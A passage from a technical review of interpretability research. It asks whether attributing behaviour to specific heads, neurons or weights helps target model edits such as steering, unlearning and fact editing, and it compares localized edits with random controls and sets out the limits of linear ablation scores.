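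With no restriction on heads, the trained edit gave a nearly perfect balance of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than ITI. It worked about as well when restricted to the 16 heads with the best probes, but in many cases it also worked about as well when restricted to the random sets of heads that had failed under simple steering.

Editing sixteen heads might be enough to make a model do almost anything, so Wang and Veitch also edited 24 randomly sampled heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits worked as well as tuning the whole model. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would work as well, although a sample this small is compatible with anything from about 70 to 430.

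The other 19 heads did less well, so location still matters when only one head is edited. None of the five successful heads had high probe accuracy, but this is weak evidence against probes, because a random sample of 24 would usually contain none of the top 16 heads.

### Forgetting facts stored in a known place

Perhaps probes are just a poor way to find truthfulness, and editing heads found by a better method would work better than editing random ones. Lee and colleagues tested this possibility for unlearning (training a model to forget something).

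They first compared three existing localization methods with random choice. The models had learned 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors and were then trained to forget 10% of them. Each method selected 10% of the "value vectors", the weights that determine what each MLP neuron writes, and training changed only those. The Activations method ranks neurons by how strongly they fire and how much they write, while MemFlex and WAGLE use gradients to look for weights that affect the unwanted answers more than the other answers.

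Stronger unlearning also does more damage elsewhere, so Lee and colleagues compared the methods across a range of strengths. They blended the original and unlearned models in steps of 5% and measured the area under the curve of forgetting against retention. They also scored forgetting at the point where general usefulness had fallen to 95% of its starting value. Higher is better on both measures.

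| Choice of weights | Llama 3.1 8B: area | Llama 3.1 8B: forgetting at 95% | OLMo 2 7B: area | OLMo 2 7B: forgetting at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random choice did best in every column, though some gaps are small. In follow-up tests on Llama, WAGLE did slightly better on area when the share of value vectors was 5% or the unlearning method was different, but it still did worse on the other measure.

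These results could still mean that all three methods look in the wrong place. Lee and colleagues therefore chose the place themselves:

1. Train the model on the 90% of answers it should keep, changing any weights.
2. Pick a random 10% of the value vectors and train the model on the remaining answers, changing only those. Whatever the model learned in this step is now in a known region.
3. Pick another 10% from outside that region.
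4. Unlearn the answers by training only the true region, or only the other one, and compare.

They ran this with four unlearning methods on two models and scored each result on both measures, for 16 comparisons in total. The true region scored better in nine and the random region in seven. The smallest p-value was 0.31. There was also no significant difference in a smaller experiment with invented personal records (p = 0.44).

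Ordinary unlearning penalises only the model's answers, and many settings of the weights can satisfy that objective. So the researchers also trained the model to match, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of the model from step 1, which had never seen the answers. Changing a random region reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the true region.

The experiment can't rule out a modest advantage for the true region. Each setting was run with five random seeds, and some forgetting scores had a standard deviation of nearly 2, larger than any difference between regions. The regions were also large. In Llama, 10% of the value vectors is almost 190 million weights, which is a lot for an edit that has to suppress 400 answers.

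The true region is clearly better for one edit, which is restoring the region's old weights. The models before and after step 2 differ only in that region, so this edit would undo the learning exactly, with no side effects. But anyone who still had the old weights could use the old model instead.

### Present contribution and leverage

Editing one part of a model can change a behaviour that another part produces, so these results are not surprising. Suppose a model's output is u + v, with u = 1 and v = 0, and its answer depends on whether the output is positive. Ablating u reduces the output to 0, and ablating v changes nothing. An attribution would give u a score of 1 and v a score of 0, and these scores predict the effect of every ablation exactly.

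Yet an editor who wants a negative output can set v to −2 just as well as u to −1. Either edit changes a value by 2 and makes the output −1.

Attribution by ablation measures a component's present contribution, the difference between the output now and the output with the component off. What matters for an edit is the component's leverage, which is how far the permitted changes at that component can move the output:

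contribution = f(now) − f(ablated)

leverage = the largest |f(changed) − f(now)| over all permitted changes

If ablation is the only edit allowed, a component's leverage is the size of its contribution, so an accurate attribution identifies the best component to ablate. If the editor may add multiples of one precomputed vector, leverage depends on whether adding that vector has a useful effect. If training may choose any new values, a component has leverage as long as it can write something that later layers respond to, and many components can.

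Chosen components should therefore lose their advantage over random ones as the edit becomes less constrained. Wang and Veitch found this when they moved from simple steering to training at the same heads. Ablation is a restrictive edit, and Bair and colleagues found that ablating five chosen heads damaged a model's maths far more than ablating five random ones.

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example that resembles the sum. Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck repeating an entry when asked for a long list. In the smallest model, zeroing the neurons that most promoted the loops left some loops in place. Multiplying the output weights of one such neuron by −0.8 eliminated the loops on the prompts used to develop the edit. The negative multiplier reverses the neuron's contribution, which zeroing would only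 remove. The best layers to edit were 10 and 12, although ablation had the largest effect on the loops in layers 13 to 15.

An editor can also try to estimate leverage directly. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) steered heads towards their average output on maths problems that the model answers correctly. They scored each head by how far its steering vector would shift the model's first word towards words that tend to begin correct answers. The score worked because it estimated the effect of the edit itself. Steering the top eight heads in Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 40.8% to 45.0%. Steering eight random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%, and steering the heads with the best probes lowered accuracy to 23.6%.

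Probes don't reliably help choose heads, even for simple steering. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) chose heads to steer by how well their activations separated two kinds of example, and found no consistent advantage over steering random heads.

Other work suggests that edits in many parts of a large model can be effective. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a steering vector at one layer at a time and improved reasoning at most layers, though no single layer matched steering all of them. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) trained a randomly chosen 0.1% of the weights in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The average score on eleven tasks was 70.9, compared with 70.2 for training every weight. With 0.001% of the weights, it fell to 66.7.

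### What a tie can hide

Random components that match the chosen ones on the target may still be worse in other ways.

Editing randomly chosen components can cause more side effects than targeted editing. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) steered models that had received conflicting instructions. Steering a random half of the heads worked substantially worse than steering heads chosen by their direct effect on the output, and it made the model's output collapse about 17 times as often.

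In unlearning, the evidence on side effects is mixed. Boglioni and colleagues trained only the weights that held the unwanted details, and their seven-billion-parameter model lost at most 1.5 points on MMLU. It lost 25 to 31 points with a leading method that could change any weight. But the two methods also used different training objectives, and the researchers didn't try the first one on an equally large random set of weights. Lee and colleagues did run that control, and training the true region had no clear advantage in preserving other knowledge. They didn't test whether the forgotten answers would return after more training. Boglioni and colleagues found the largest benefit of knowing the location in a test of that kind, at least for email addresses. For phone and driver's licence numbers, the method that didn't use the location was equally good at keeping the answers from returning.

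Random components may also need a larger change. In the comparison of existing localization methods, Lee and colleagues used a learning rate six times as high for random weights as for those chosen by Activations or WAGLE. However, they used the same rate for the true and random regions. Xu and Zhang found that the fewer random weights they trained, the higher the learning rate had to be and the further the weights ended up from their starting values. Wang and Veitch raised the learning rate twentyfold when they went from all heads to one. A larger change gives an editor more reason to check for side effects, though it isn't necessarily more harmful.

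Another possible difference is the amount of data an edit needs. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, trained a fixed vector for each of a few heads on at most 500 examples and found that the choice of heads did matter. Averaged over three models and three tasks, accuracy was 69.4% with random heads, 71.9% with heads chosen by probes, and 73.4% with heads chosen by a preliminary round of training. On TruthfulQA, heads chosen by probes scored 10.5 points higher than random heads in Llama 2-7B, but only 1.5 and 2.2 points higher in the other two models.

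This seems to contradict Wang and Veitch, but lack of data probably isn't the main reason. Yin and colleagues trained on 326 TruthfulQA questions, and Wang and Veitch on about 490. A more likely reason is that Yin and colleagues used a less flexible edit, a fixed vector that can't adjust its strength to the input. The measure also differed. Yin and colleagues counted how often the model gave the true answer the highest probability in a fixed list, whereas Wang and Veitch mainly judged answers the model wrote itself. When Wang and Veitch scored fixed answers too, the heads with the best probes kept a slight advantage over random ones. No one has yet tested the effect of data directly by varying its amount while comparing chosen and random heads.

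### Drawing a fair control

The result of a random control also depends on which components can be drawn. If the chosen heads are all in late layers and the random heads come from any layer, the comparison may show only that late layers matter. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore matched their random edits to the chosen ones by layer, operation and number of units. On new prompts, editing the chosen units worked clearly better in four of the eight combinations of model and reasoning mode. In three others, including both modes of the 26-billion-parameter model, editing random units worked about as well, so the edit to that model isn't evidence that the choice of units mattered.

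Reasonable ways of matching random components to the chosen ones can give different results. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) tested attention heads that supposedly handle images. One set beat every random set matched by layer and by attention to the image, but not every set matched by layer alone. The number of random draws also limits how small the p-value can be. A set that beats all of 20 draws has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.05, while one that beats all of 250 has a p-value of about 0.004.

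The localized part must also be small enough for a comparison with randomly chosen components to be informative. In *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), for example, fine-tuning worked best when the "localized" part included nearly 80% of the available components.

### Which claim a random control tests

A random control tests the third of the four claims that "accurate attribution justifies targeted edits" can mean, that an edit works better at the components chosen by attribution than elsewhere. The result holds only for the kind of edit and the measure of success used in the comparison.

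The claim that the target changes as predicted can be true even when editing random components works equally well, as in the sum u + v. The claim that the edit leaves other behaviour unchanged needs a separate test, because edits to chosen and random components might damage that behaviour equally.

The fourth claim is that attribution also guides edits other than ablation. For this to hold, rewriting the chosen components must work better than rewriting randomly chosen ones. It did not for components chosen by probes in Wang and Veitch's experiment, or for the true storage region in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. But neither a probe nor a known storage region is an attribution that predicts the effects of unseen ablations, so the fourth claim remains untested for scores like COAR's.

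Locating components by their present contribution to a prediction is useful even if editing a random component would work just as well. Someone who wants to know why u + v is positive, or who can only switch parts off, needs to know that u makes the sum positive. Wang and Veitch therefore go too far when they write that they see "no useful sense of localization" in which a random location would be just as good.

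## The view that attribution helps only when it finds where information is stored

Localization may have done no better than random choice because most methods identify the wrong components. Guo and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) argue that these methods tend to select the components that turn a fact into an answer. In their experiments, edits lasted better when training changed only the MLP layers that retrieve the fact.

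### Lookup and read-out

According to the earlier research that Guo and colleagues build on, a model completes the prompt "LeBron James plays the sport of" in three steps. The first few layers combine the tokens of the name. The next MLP layers look up stored facts about the person, including the sport, and add them to the residual stream at the name. Later attention heads and MLP layers then read the sport out by moving it to the end of the prompt and converting it into the next word.

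A read-out component can matter greatly to the output and still be a poor place to edit. Suppose the lookup layers write s = 1 into the stream when an athlete plays basketball. One read-out component, r, completes sentences, and another, q, answers multiple-choice questions. The model's preference for "basketball" is then

sentence completion: r × s

multiple choice: q × s

with r and q both equal to 1. On sentence completions, ablating r or ablating s lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the two look equally important. But if an editor zeroes r, the model still picks basketball from a list, and a little retraining of r would bring the completions back. Zeroing s removes the answer in both formats.

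An attribution could therefore correctly predict how every ablation affects sentence completions without showing which component to edit. Adding multiple-choice questions to the target examples would solve the problem in this toy model, because s affects the answers and r doesn't. The problem therefore comes from the choice of examples, not from inaccurate scores. Guo and colleagues don't try this remedy.

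There is a second difficulty in real models. Guo and colleagues expect lookup to be spread over several MLP layers, each with a small effect on the output, while a few read-out components have large direct effects. They use the term "output tracing" for any method that judges components only by their effect on the output. These methods include causal tracing and attribution patching, and would include COAR.

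### Finding the lookup layers

The experiments used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and two sets of facts. One lists 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. The other contains only the facts from CounterFact that the model already completed correctly with a probability above 50%.

For the athletes, they trained probes to predict the sport from the model's activations after each layer. Probe accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so the researchers chose the MLPs in those layers.

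The answers in CounterFact are too varied for a probe to classify. There, the researchers used path patching, which changes what one component passes to another and leaves its other connections alone:

1. Patch the direct path from each attention head and MLP to the output, and measure the change in the gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. Components with a large effect belong to the read-out.
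2. Patch the path from each MLP to those read-out components, and measure the same gap.
3. Keep the MLPs that change the gap by more than 0.02.

This procedure also measures effects on the output but, unlike output tracing, counts only those that pass through the read-out. The second half of the method is therefore closer to attribution than the contrast between the two approaches suggests.

To make an edit, Guo and colleagues trained the chosen components to give a new answer, preserve other facts and keep predicting ordinary text. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections had equal numbers of trainable weights. For comparison, the researchers also trained all the MLPs and the whole model.

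### Other question formats

Most selections did about equally well on prompts in the training format, but they differed when the researchers asked for the same facts as multiple-choice questions. The table shows the results of training the models to forget the sport of every basketball player. Low values in the middle two columns mean successful forgetting.

| Components trained | Right answer, training format | Right answer, multiple choice | MMLU |
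|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The attribution patching result closely matches the toy model. The edited models never output "basketball" when completing a sentence, but still selected it from a list about three quarters of the time.

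The advantage over training the whole model is much smaller. Guessing among the four sports would be right 25% of the time, and both edits brought accuracy below that. The random components are also a weak control, because editing them hardly worked even in the training format. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the lookup layers, causal tracing and the whole model, but reused the causal tracing rate for the random components.

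The three selections that did well on multiple choice all included every lookup MLP. This task is therefore good evidence that an edit needs to reach the lookup layers, but weaker evidence that it should be confined to them.

Confining the edits mattered more when the researchers gave 16 or 64 individual athletes a new, wrong sport. Only edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where the models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than after the alternative edits. When the researchers instead turned every player of one sport into a golfer, most selections of components performed about equally.

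On CounterFact, the lookup edits again did best on multiple choice and caused slightly fewer unwanted changes to similar facts. They usually did best on reworded prompts too, but editing random components did better there when the researchers edited 64 facts in four batches.

### Retraining and hidden knowledge

An edit that only blocks the read-out should be easy to undo. To test this, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then asked about the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers after edits chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

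However, edits to random components, all MLPs or the whole model also resisted retraining fairly well. The test is therefore stronger evidence that causal tracing chose a bad place to edit than that the lookup layers were an unusually good one. It also distinguished between the edits on only one of the tasks. After the edits that turned all players of a sport into golfers, every model recovered completely, since it could infer the remaining answers from the retraining examples. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%.

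The researchers also checked whether the edited models still represented the old answers, using probes trained on athletes whose sports they hadn't edited. After edits chosen by output tracing, the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly. Edits to the lookup layers left the least trace of it, although in Gemma-2-9B, training all MLPs, random MLPs or the whole model was about as effective at removing it.

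This fits the idea that edits guided by output tracing leave the stored fact unchanged, but it isn't an independent test. The researchers had used the same kind of probe to choose the lookup layers for the athletes, so we would expect training those layers to change the probe's readings.

In one experiment, the researchers ablated the chosen components by learning which individual weights to zero. To stop a model from naming basketball in the original format, they needed to zero far fewer weights in the components chosen by output tracing than in the lookup layers. But only the ablations in the lookup layers also worked on multiple-choice questions. The output-tracing components are therefore the better choice for changing one kind of output with the smallest possible ablation, but not for removing the knowledge.

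The explanation for these results fits attribution patching better than causal tracing. For a set of 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the read-out MLPs but 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing selected 30% of the read-out weights and 36% of the lookup weights, so by this measure it didn't favour the read-out. In Gemma-2-9B it pointed to some of the lookup layers.

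### Planting information in known weights

All these comparisons depend on judging where the model stores a fact. Boglioni and colleagues point out that such judgements easily become circular. If researchers use one attribution method to decide where a fact is stored and then test another method against the result, they learn whether the two methods agree, but not whether either is right. One solution is to plant the information in chosen weights, as Lee and colleagues did.

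In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) ran an early test of this kind. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a small random set of MLP neurons and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorized the sentence. They checked whether five localization methods could find the chosen neurons.

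All five methods did much better than chance. The best one learns to switch off many neurons at once. When 0.1% of neurons stored the sentence and the method could select 0.5%, it found more than 80% of the neurons that stored it in three of the four models.

Chang and colleagues then applied the same methods to passages that models had memorized during ordinary training, such as poems and postal addresses. Nobody knows where these passages are stored, so the researchers zeroed the neurons each method identified and measured how much of the passage the model forgot. With the best method, zeroing 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B lowered accuracy on the target passage by 57.7 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

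The five methods ranked in the same order on both tests, which suggests that success on planted information is some evidence of success on natural memories. But the ablations also lowered accuracy on other memorized passages by 14.7 points. Removing one address often damaged the memory of other addresses, and removing one literary passage damaged the memory of other literary passages. Either the method missed the neurons specific to a passage, or the model uses the same neurons for several related passages.

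### LACUNA

LACUNA, which Boglioni and colleagues released in July 2026, plants information in individual weights instead of whole neurons, and uses it to test unlearning methods. The procedure is:

1. Divide 1,200 invented people into six groups, and assign each group its own random 5% of the weights. These weights are scattered throughout the model, except in its last two layers and a few other excluded parts.
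2. Continue training the model on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Ordinary text may change any weight, but text about a person may change only the weights assigned to that person's group.
3. Train the last two layers to answer questions, using a separate set of people.
4. Keep the people whose details the model can repeat. Ask an unlearning method to remove details planted with three of the groups and preserve details planted with the other three.
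5. Check whether the method mainly changed the weights that held the details to be forgotten.

The last step produces a location score, the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right region shows more sign of targeted change than one from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect. Boglioni and colleagues measured change in several ways and scored each method by its best result.

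They tested three existing methods on models with one billion and seven billion parameters. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT, rewrites MLP weights in five early layers. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to train. SimNPO trains the whole model to avoid the unwanted answers. A fourth method, OracleGrad, is given the true location and trains only the weights there, raising the error on the details to be forgotten and lowering it on those to be kept. The table gives the results for email addresses. It measures forgetting by the share of an address's tokens that the model still predicted correctly.

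| Method | Location score, 1B | Location score, 7B | Still correct, 1B | Still correct, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 0.512 | 17.7% | 9.8% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 0.911 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The existing methods scored at or barely above chance on location, for every kind of detail and both model sizes. OracleGrad scored high only because it couldn't change any weights except those that stored the information.

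Targeting the true location clearly helped with email addresses in the smaller model. In the larger one, MemFlex made the model forget just as much without finding the location, and the model still predicted every token of the details it was meant to keep. But the average probability it gave those details fell to nearly zero, compared with 99.9% after OracleGrad. For phone numbers, SimNPO left fewer tokens correct than OracleGrad, at 1.7% against 6.3% in the smaller model and 1.1% against 11.0% in the larger.

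So a method can suppress an answer without changing the weights that store it. Boglioni and colleagues therefore also tested whether the forgotten details would come back. They retrained each model on other personal details it had memorized, then prompted it for each forgotten detail 200 times. Models treated with AlphaEdit or MemFlex output many of the email addresses, and those treated with OracleGrad output the fewest. SimNPO was in between, except on phone and driver's licence numbers, where it matched OracleGrad.

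These results support the view that targeting the true location affects how long forgetting lasts. But there was no random control, so part of OracleGrad's advantage may come from its training objective.

Some methods also have almost no way to get a good location score. Because LACUNA scatters its planted weights at random, every neuron and attention head contains roughly the same proportion of them. A method that chooses whole components can't separate planted weights from the rest, and could beat chance only by changing some weights within a component more than others. COAR would face the same problem, since it scores filters or rows of weights. In preliminary trials, Boglioni and colleagues planted details in whole heads and neurons, and the models memorized them about equally well. A version of LACUNA built that way would be a fairer test of component attribution.

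### A known location may not be the best place to edit

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing where a fact is stored is enough to choose where to edit. They planted invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B through either the model's own weights or a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model. A localization score distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an accuracy of 0.98 on the same scale as LACUNA's location score. They then tried to make the model forget 36 facts by training either the model's own weights or the adapter.

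Training the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, wherever the fact was stored. The better place to edit matched the storage location in only 17 cases. This is a clear example where knowing where a fact was stored didn't help choose where to edit it, but the two options are very different kinds of weights, and the adapter may have been easier to train. Location could still matter when an editor has to choose among similar components.

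Qian and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which MLP weights to edit when unlearning facts about fictional authors. Random choice beat seven of the nine existing or purpose-built alternatives under both unlearning objectives they tried. One of the seven was based on activation patching. Their own method, which estimates how the planned update would affect the unwanted answers and the knowledge to be kept, did only slightly better than random choice.

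The weights it selected also depended heavily on the unlearning objective. Of all the weights selected under either of two closely related objectives, only 14% were selected under both. If the best weights to change depend that much on how the editor plans to change them, no single map of where facts are stored can identify those weights.

### Natural storage

Planted information may be easier to isolate than what a model learns in ordinary training. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on children's stories and repeated 100 of them 128 times. In one version the repeated stories were ordinary, and in the other they had random strings of tokens attached. The researchers then used two localization methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorized text and removed them.

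Removing the ordinary stories damaged the model's general ability more than removing the random strings did. One method removed the random strings very effectively but struggled to remove the stories at all. Ghosal and colleagues explain that a model can memorize natural text by reusing its general knowledge of language, and they prove in a simplified setting that training is biased toward this solution over one that keeps the memorized text separate from that knowledge. Phone and licence numbers are much more like random strings than like stories, so results from LACUNA may overstate how well removal works for other kinds of knowledge.

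Ghosal and colleagues forced a model to store repeated stories in chosen neurons by letting those stories change one set of neurons and all other text change another. Removing the first set still made the model worse at predicting new text, and the harm grew as training went on, because the two sets had come to depend on each other. LACUNA avoids part of this problem by letting ordinary text train every weight. Even so, its models couldn't memorize a usable number of details when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, and with 5% they memorized fewer than models trained without restrictions. This suggests an unrestricted model would spread such details across more of its weights.

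Finding where a model naturally stores information also takes a good deal of human judgement. Guo and colleagues analysed each dataset separately, and their probes require answers that fall into a few known categories. They also found attention heads after layer 2 that affected how the model represented an athlete's sport, but they left these out because earlier work had attributed fact lookup mainly to MLPs.

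Leaving out attention might be a mistake. *AI Engram* (2026) found that an unlearning edit worked as well as a full edit when it changed only the weights that control where attention heads attend and which MLP neurons fire. When the edit left those weights unchanged, it failed almost completely. The paper concludes that the memories are stored there. But as Hase and colleagues argued about facts, an edit can succeed in one place when the information is in another, so this result doesn't establish where the memories are stored.

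A further complication is that a model may look up the same fact twice. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films. They ran the original model on a prompt but switched to the fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens. Unlike activation patching, this doesn't overwrite what earlier layers have computed, so it can better distinguish a component that supplies a fact from one that only passes it on.

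Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt restored nearly all of the new knowledge, while using them everywhere else restored almost none. For some models and prompts, either position alone was enough. Nief and colleagues traced part of the process at the last token to MLPs in the final layers, which had learned the particular facts and not just how to read them out. If ordinary training stores facts the same way, an edit confined to the early lookup layers could leave a second copy in the layers that Guo and colleagues treat as read-out.

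## Interactions between components and the limits of a linear prediction

If a model holds two copies of a fact, ablating either copy may do nothing, while ablating both removes the answer. No sum of separate scores can represent this. An attribution can still predict the effects of random ablations very well in such a model, because they rarely remove both copies at once, but an editor may want to ablate exactly those two.

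### What a regression weight measures

COAR gets its scores from a linear regression on random ablations. Suppose each run switches every component off independently with probability p. (COAR ablates sets of a fixed size, so what follows is only approximately true of it.) Let xᵢ be 1 if component i is on and 0 if it is off, and let f be the model's output. Because the components go on and off independently, the regression can find each weight separately:

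wᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, f) / Var(xᵢ)

The variance of xᵢ is p(1 − p). The covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average output with i on and the average output with i off. Dividing one by the other leaves

wᵢ = (average f with i on) − (average f with i off)

Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, study the same problem in game theory, where the components are players and each run is a coalition of the players who take part. Player i's weight is then a weighted version of the Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power. It equals the average change in the result when player i joins a random coalition of the others, so it depends on how many others usually take part.

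### Backups and partners

Suppose two components, a and b, back each other up, so the output is 1 if either is on and 0 if both are off. Each is ablated with probability p = 0.1. The output is always 1 when a is on, and averages 0.9 when a is off, because b is still on 90% of the time. The weight of a is therefore 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and so is the weight of b. The regression predicts that ablating both will lower the output by 0.2, but the true drop is 1.

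Now suppose the output is 1 only if both a and b are on. With a on, the output averages 0.9, and with a off it is always 0, so each weight is 0.9. The predicted drop for ablating both is 1.8, but the true drop is again 1, because ablating either one already reduces the output to 0.

| Pair | Leave-one-out score of each | Regression weight of each | Predicted drop with both off (regression) | True drop |
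|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Partners | 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Independent, worth 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The regression's prediction for ablating both components is off by 1 − 2p, or 0.8, whether they are backups or partners. Fitting the regression with half the components ablated would remove this error, but would give each backup a weight of 0.5. The regression would then predict a drop of 0.5 for ablating one backup, which actually causes no drop. No ablation rate gives correct predictions both for ablating one backup and for ablating the pair.

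### Why the correlation stays high

If the model has 20 independent components besides the two backups, and each contributes 0.5 to the output, these 20 produce a variance of 0.45 in the output across random ablations. The backups add only 0.0099, of which the regression leaves 0.0081 unexplained. The regression therefore explains 98% of the total variance, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.99 with the true outputs. Its typical error is 0.09, about a ninth of its error when both backups are ablated.

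That error barely affects the correlation because both backups are off in only 1% of runs. A formula from Marichal and Mathonet gives the general case. A single component's effect contributes to the variance in proportion to p(1 − p), and an interaction between two components contributes in proportion to the square of that. At the 5% rate that Shah and colleagues used on ImageNet, an interaction between two filters contributes only about a twentieth as much as a single filter's effect of the same size, and an interaction among three contributes less than a four-hundredth as much.

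These errors can lead an editor to choose the wrong components. Suppose the editor wants the largest drop from two ablations, and the model contains the two partners and the 20 independent components. The partners have the highest scores, so the editor ablates both, expecting a drop of 1.8, but gets a drop of 1. Ablating one partner and one independent component would have given 1.5. With backups, the editor can overlook the best pair. If ablating each independent component caused a drop of 0.4, the two backups would be the best pair to ablate, but they would rank last. The correlation is about 0.99 in both cases.

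COAR's correlation on the ResNet-50 was much lower, at 0.65. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they had no obvious reason to expect a sum of fixed effects to work in networks whose components interact so strongly. The sum's degree of success is a real finding about random ablations, but editors don't choose components at random.

### Large ablations and small edits

COAR's edits to the ResNet-50 zero far fewer filters than its fitting runs do, in some cases 3 or 8 instead of 1,136. This difference matters if a filter's effect depends on many others. If it depends on 20 others and 5% of filters are off, at least one of those 20 is off in 64% of runs. The filter's score then mostly describes its effect when some of the filters it depends on are off, but the edit changes a nearly intact network.

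Even the kind of interaction can change with the amount of damage. Marichal and Mathonet give the example of a majority vote among three players, where any two can win. While the third player is present, the other two are backups, since either completes the majority. Without the third player, they are partners, because winning takes both. Scores from heavily ablated networks could therefore make two components look like partners when they are backups in the intact network.

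On the other hand, a small edit involves fewer interactions. Eight filters form 28 pairs, while 1,136 form about 645,000. If the eight were typical filters, adding up their scores would probably predict the edit's effect better than it predicts the effect of a large random ablation. But the editor picks filters because they have similar effects on the same examples, and they may well serve the same function.

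### Choosing the highest scores

A score can be among the highest because the component has a large effect or because the regression overestimated that effect. The highest scores are therefore too high on average, even if the regression is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate any given effect. If none of the 22,720 filters had any effect, the highest score would still be about four standard errors above zero. If the true effects and the errors both followed bell curves centered on zero with equal spread, each component's true effect would be, on average, half its score.

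Testing on random ablations doesn't reveal this problem, because a random set contains overestimated and underestimated components in roughly equal numbers and many errors cancel. In a set of top scorers, most errors have the same sign and add up. Averaging the scores over several target examples, as COAR-EDIT does, helps to the extent that the errors differ between examples, but it isn't possible when the target is a single image.

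Evidence from real models is indirect. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* repeated its search for maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B with more runs. Ablating the top five heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 40.6 points when the scores came from 100 runs and by 52.4 points when they came from 300. The model and number of heads were the same, so the extra damage came from choosing better heads. Noisy scores evidently made the edit less effective, but the experiment doesn't show how much they overstated the effects of the chosen heads.

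### Self-repair

Language models contain many backups. In an early study of them, *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They first measured each layer's direct effect, which is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's answer, leaving out its influence on later layers. Then they ablated one attention layer at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed.

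An ablation usually did less damage than the loss of the direct effect alone would, even though it also deprives later layers of information. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which often lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so it hadn't learned to compensate by training with parts missing.

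Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour when they ablated single attention heads rather than a whole layer. It occurred in several families of models and on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between tokens, making up for most of a head's direct effect on some and hardly any on others. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

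Part of the repair happens because a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before converting it into an answer. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger than before. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect. Because of the division, even two heads in the last layer can interact. For one head in a small Pythia model, they checked the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. Zeroing the head, as an ablation edit usually does, amplified the other contributions on all of these tokens, and replacing its output with one from another text did so on 91%.

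The measured effect of an ablation includes any self-repair, so self-repair doesn't make the measurement wrong. But a linear prediction can fail when an edit removes both a component and whatever would have compensated for it, as with the two backups. Backups are also hard to list in advance because they change from prompt to prompt. When Rushing and Nanda looked at which neurons compensated most for one head, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

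Some of the repair occurs because the ablation ends a cancellation. Suppose a head adds 1 to the output and a later neuron subtracts 70% of whatever the head adds, leaving 0.3. Ablating the head lowers the output by only 0.3, because the neuron then has nothing to cancel. Ablating the neuron raises the output by 0.7. The two effects sum to a rise of 0.4, but ablating both components actually lowers the output by 0.3. A regression with p = 0.1 also wrongly predicts a rise, of 0.26. This error harms editing less than backups do, because the two scores have opposite signs and an editor who sorts by score would seldom choose both components.

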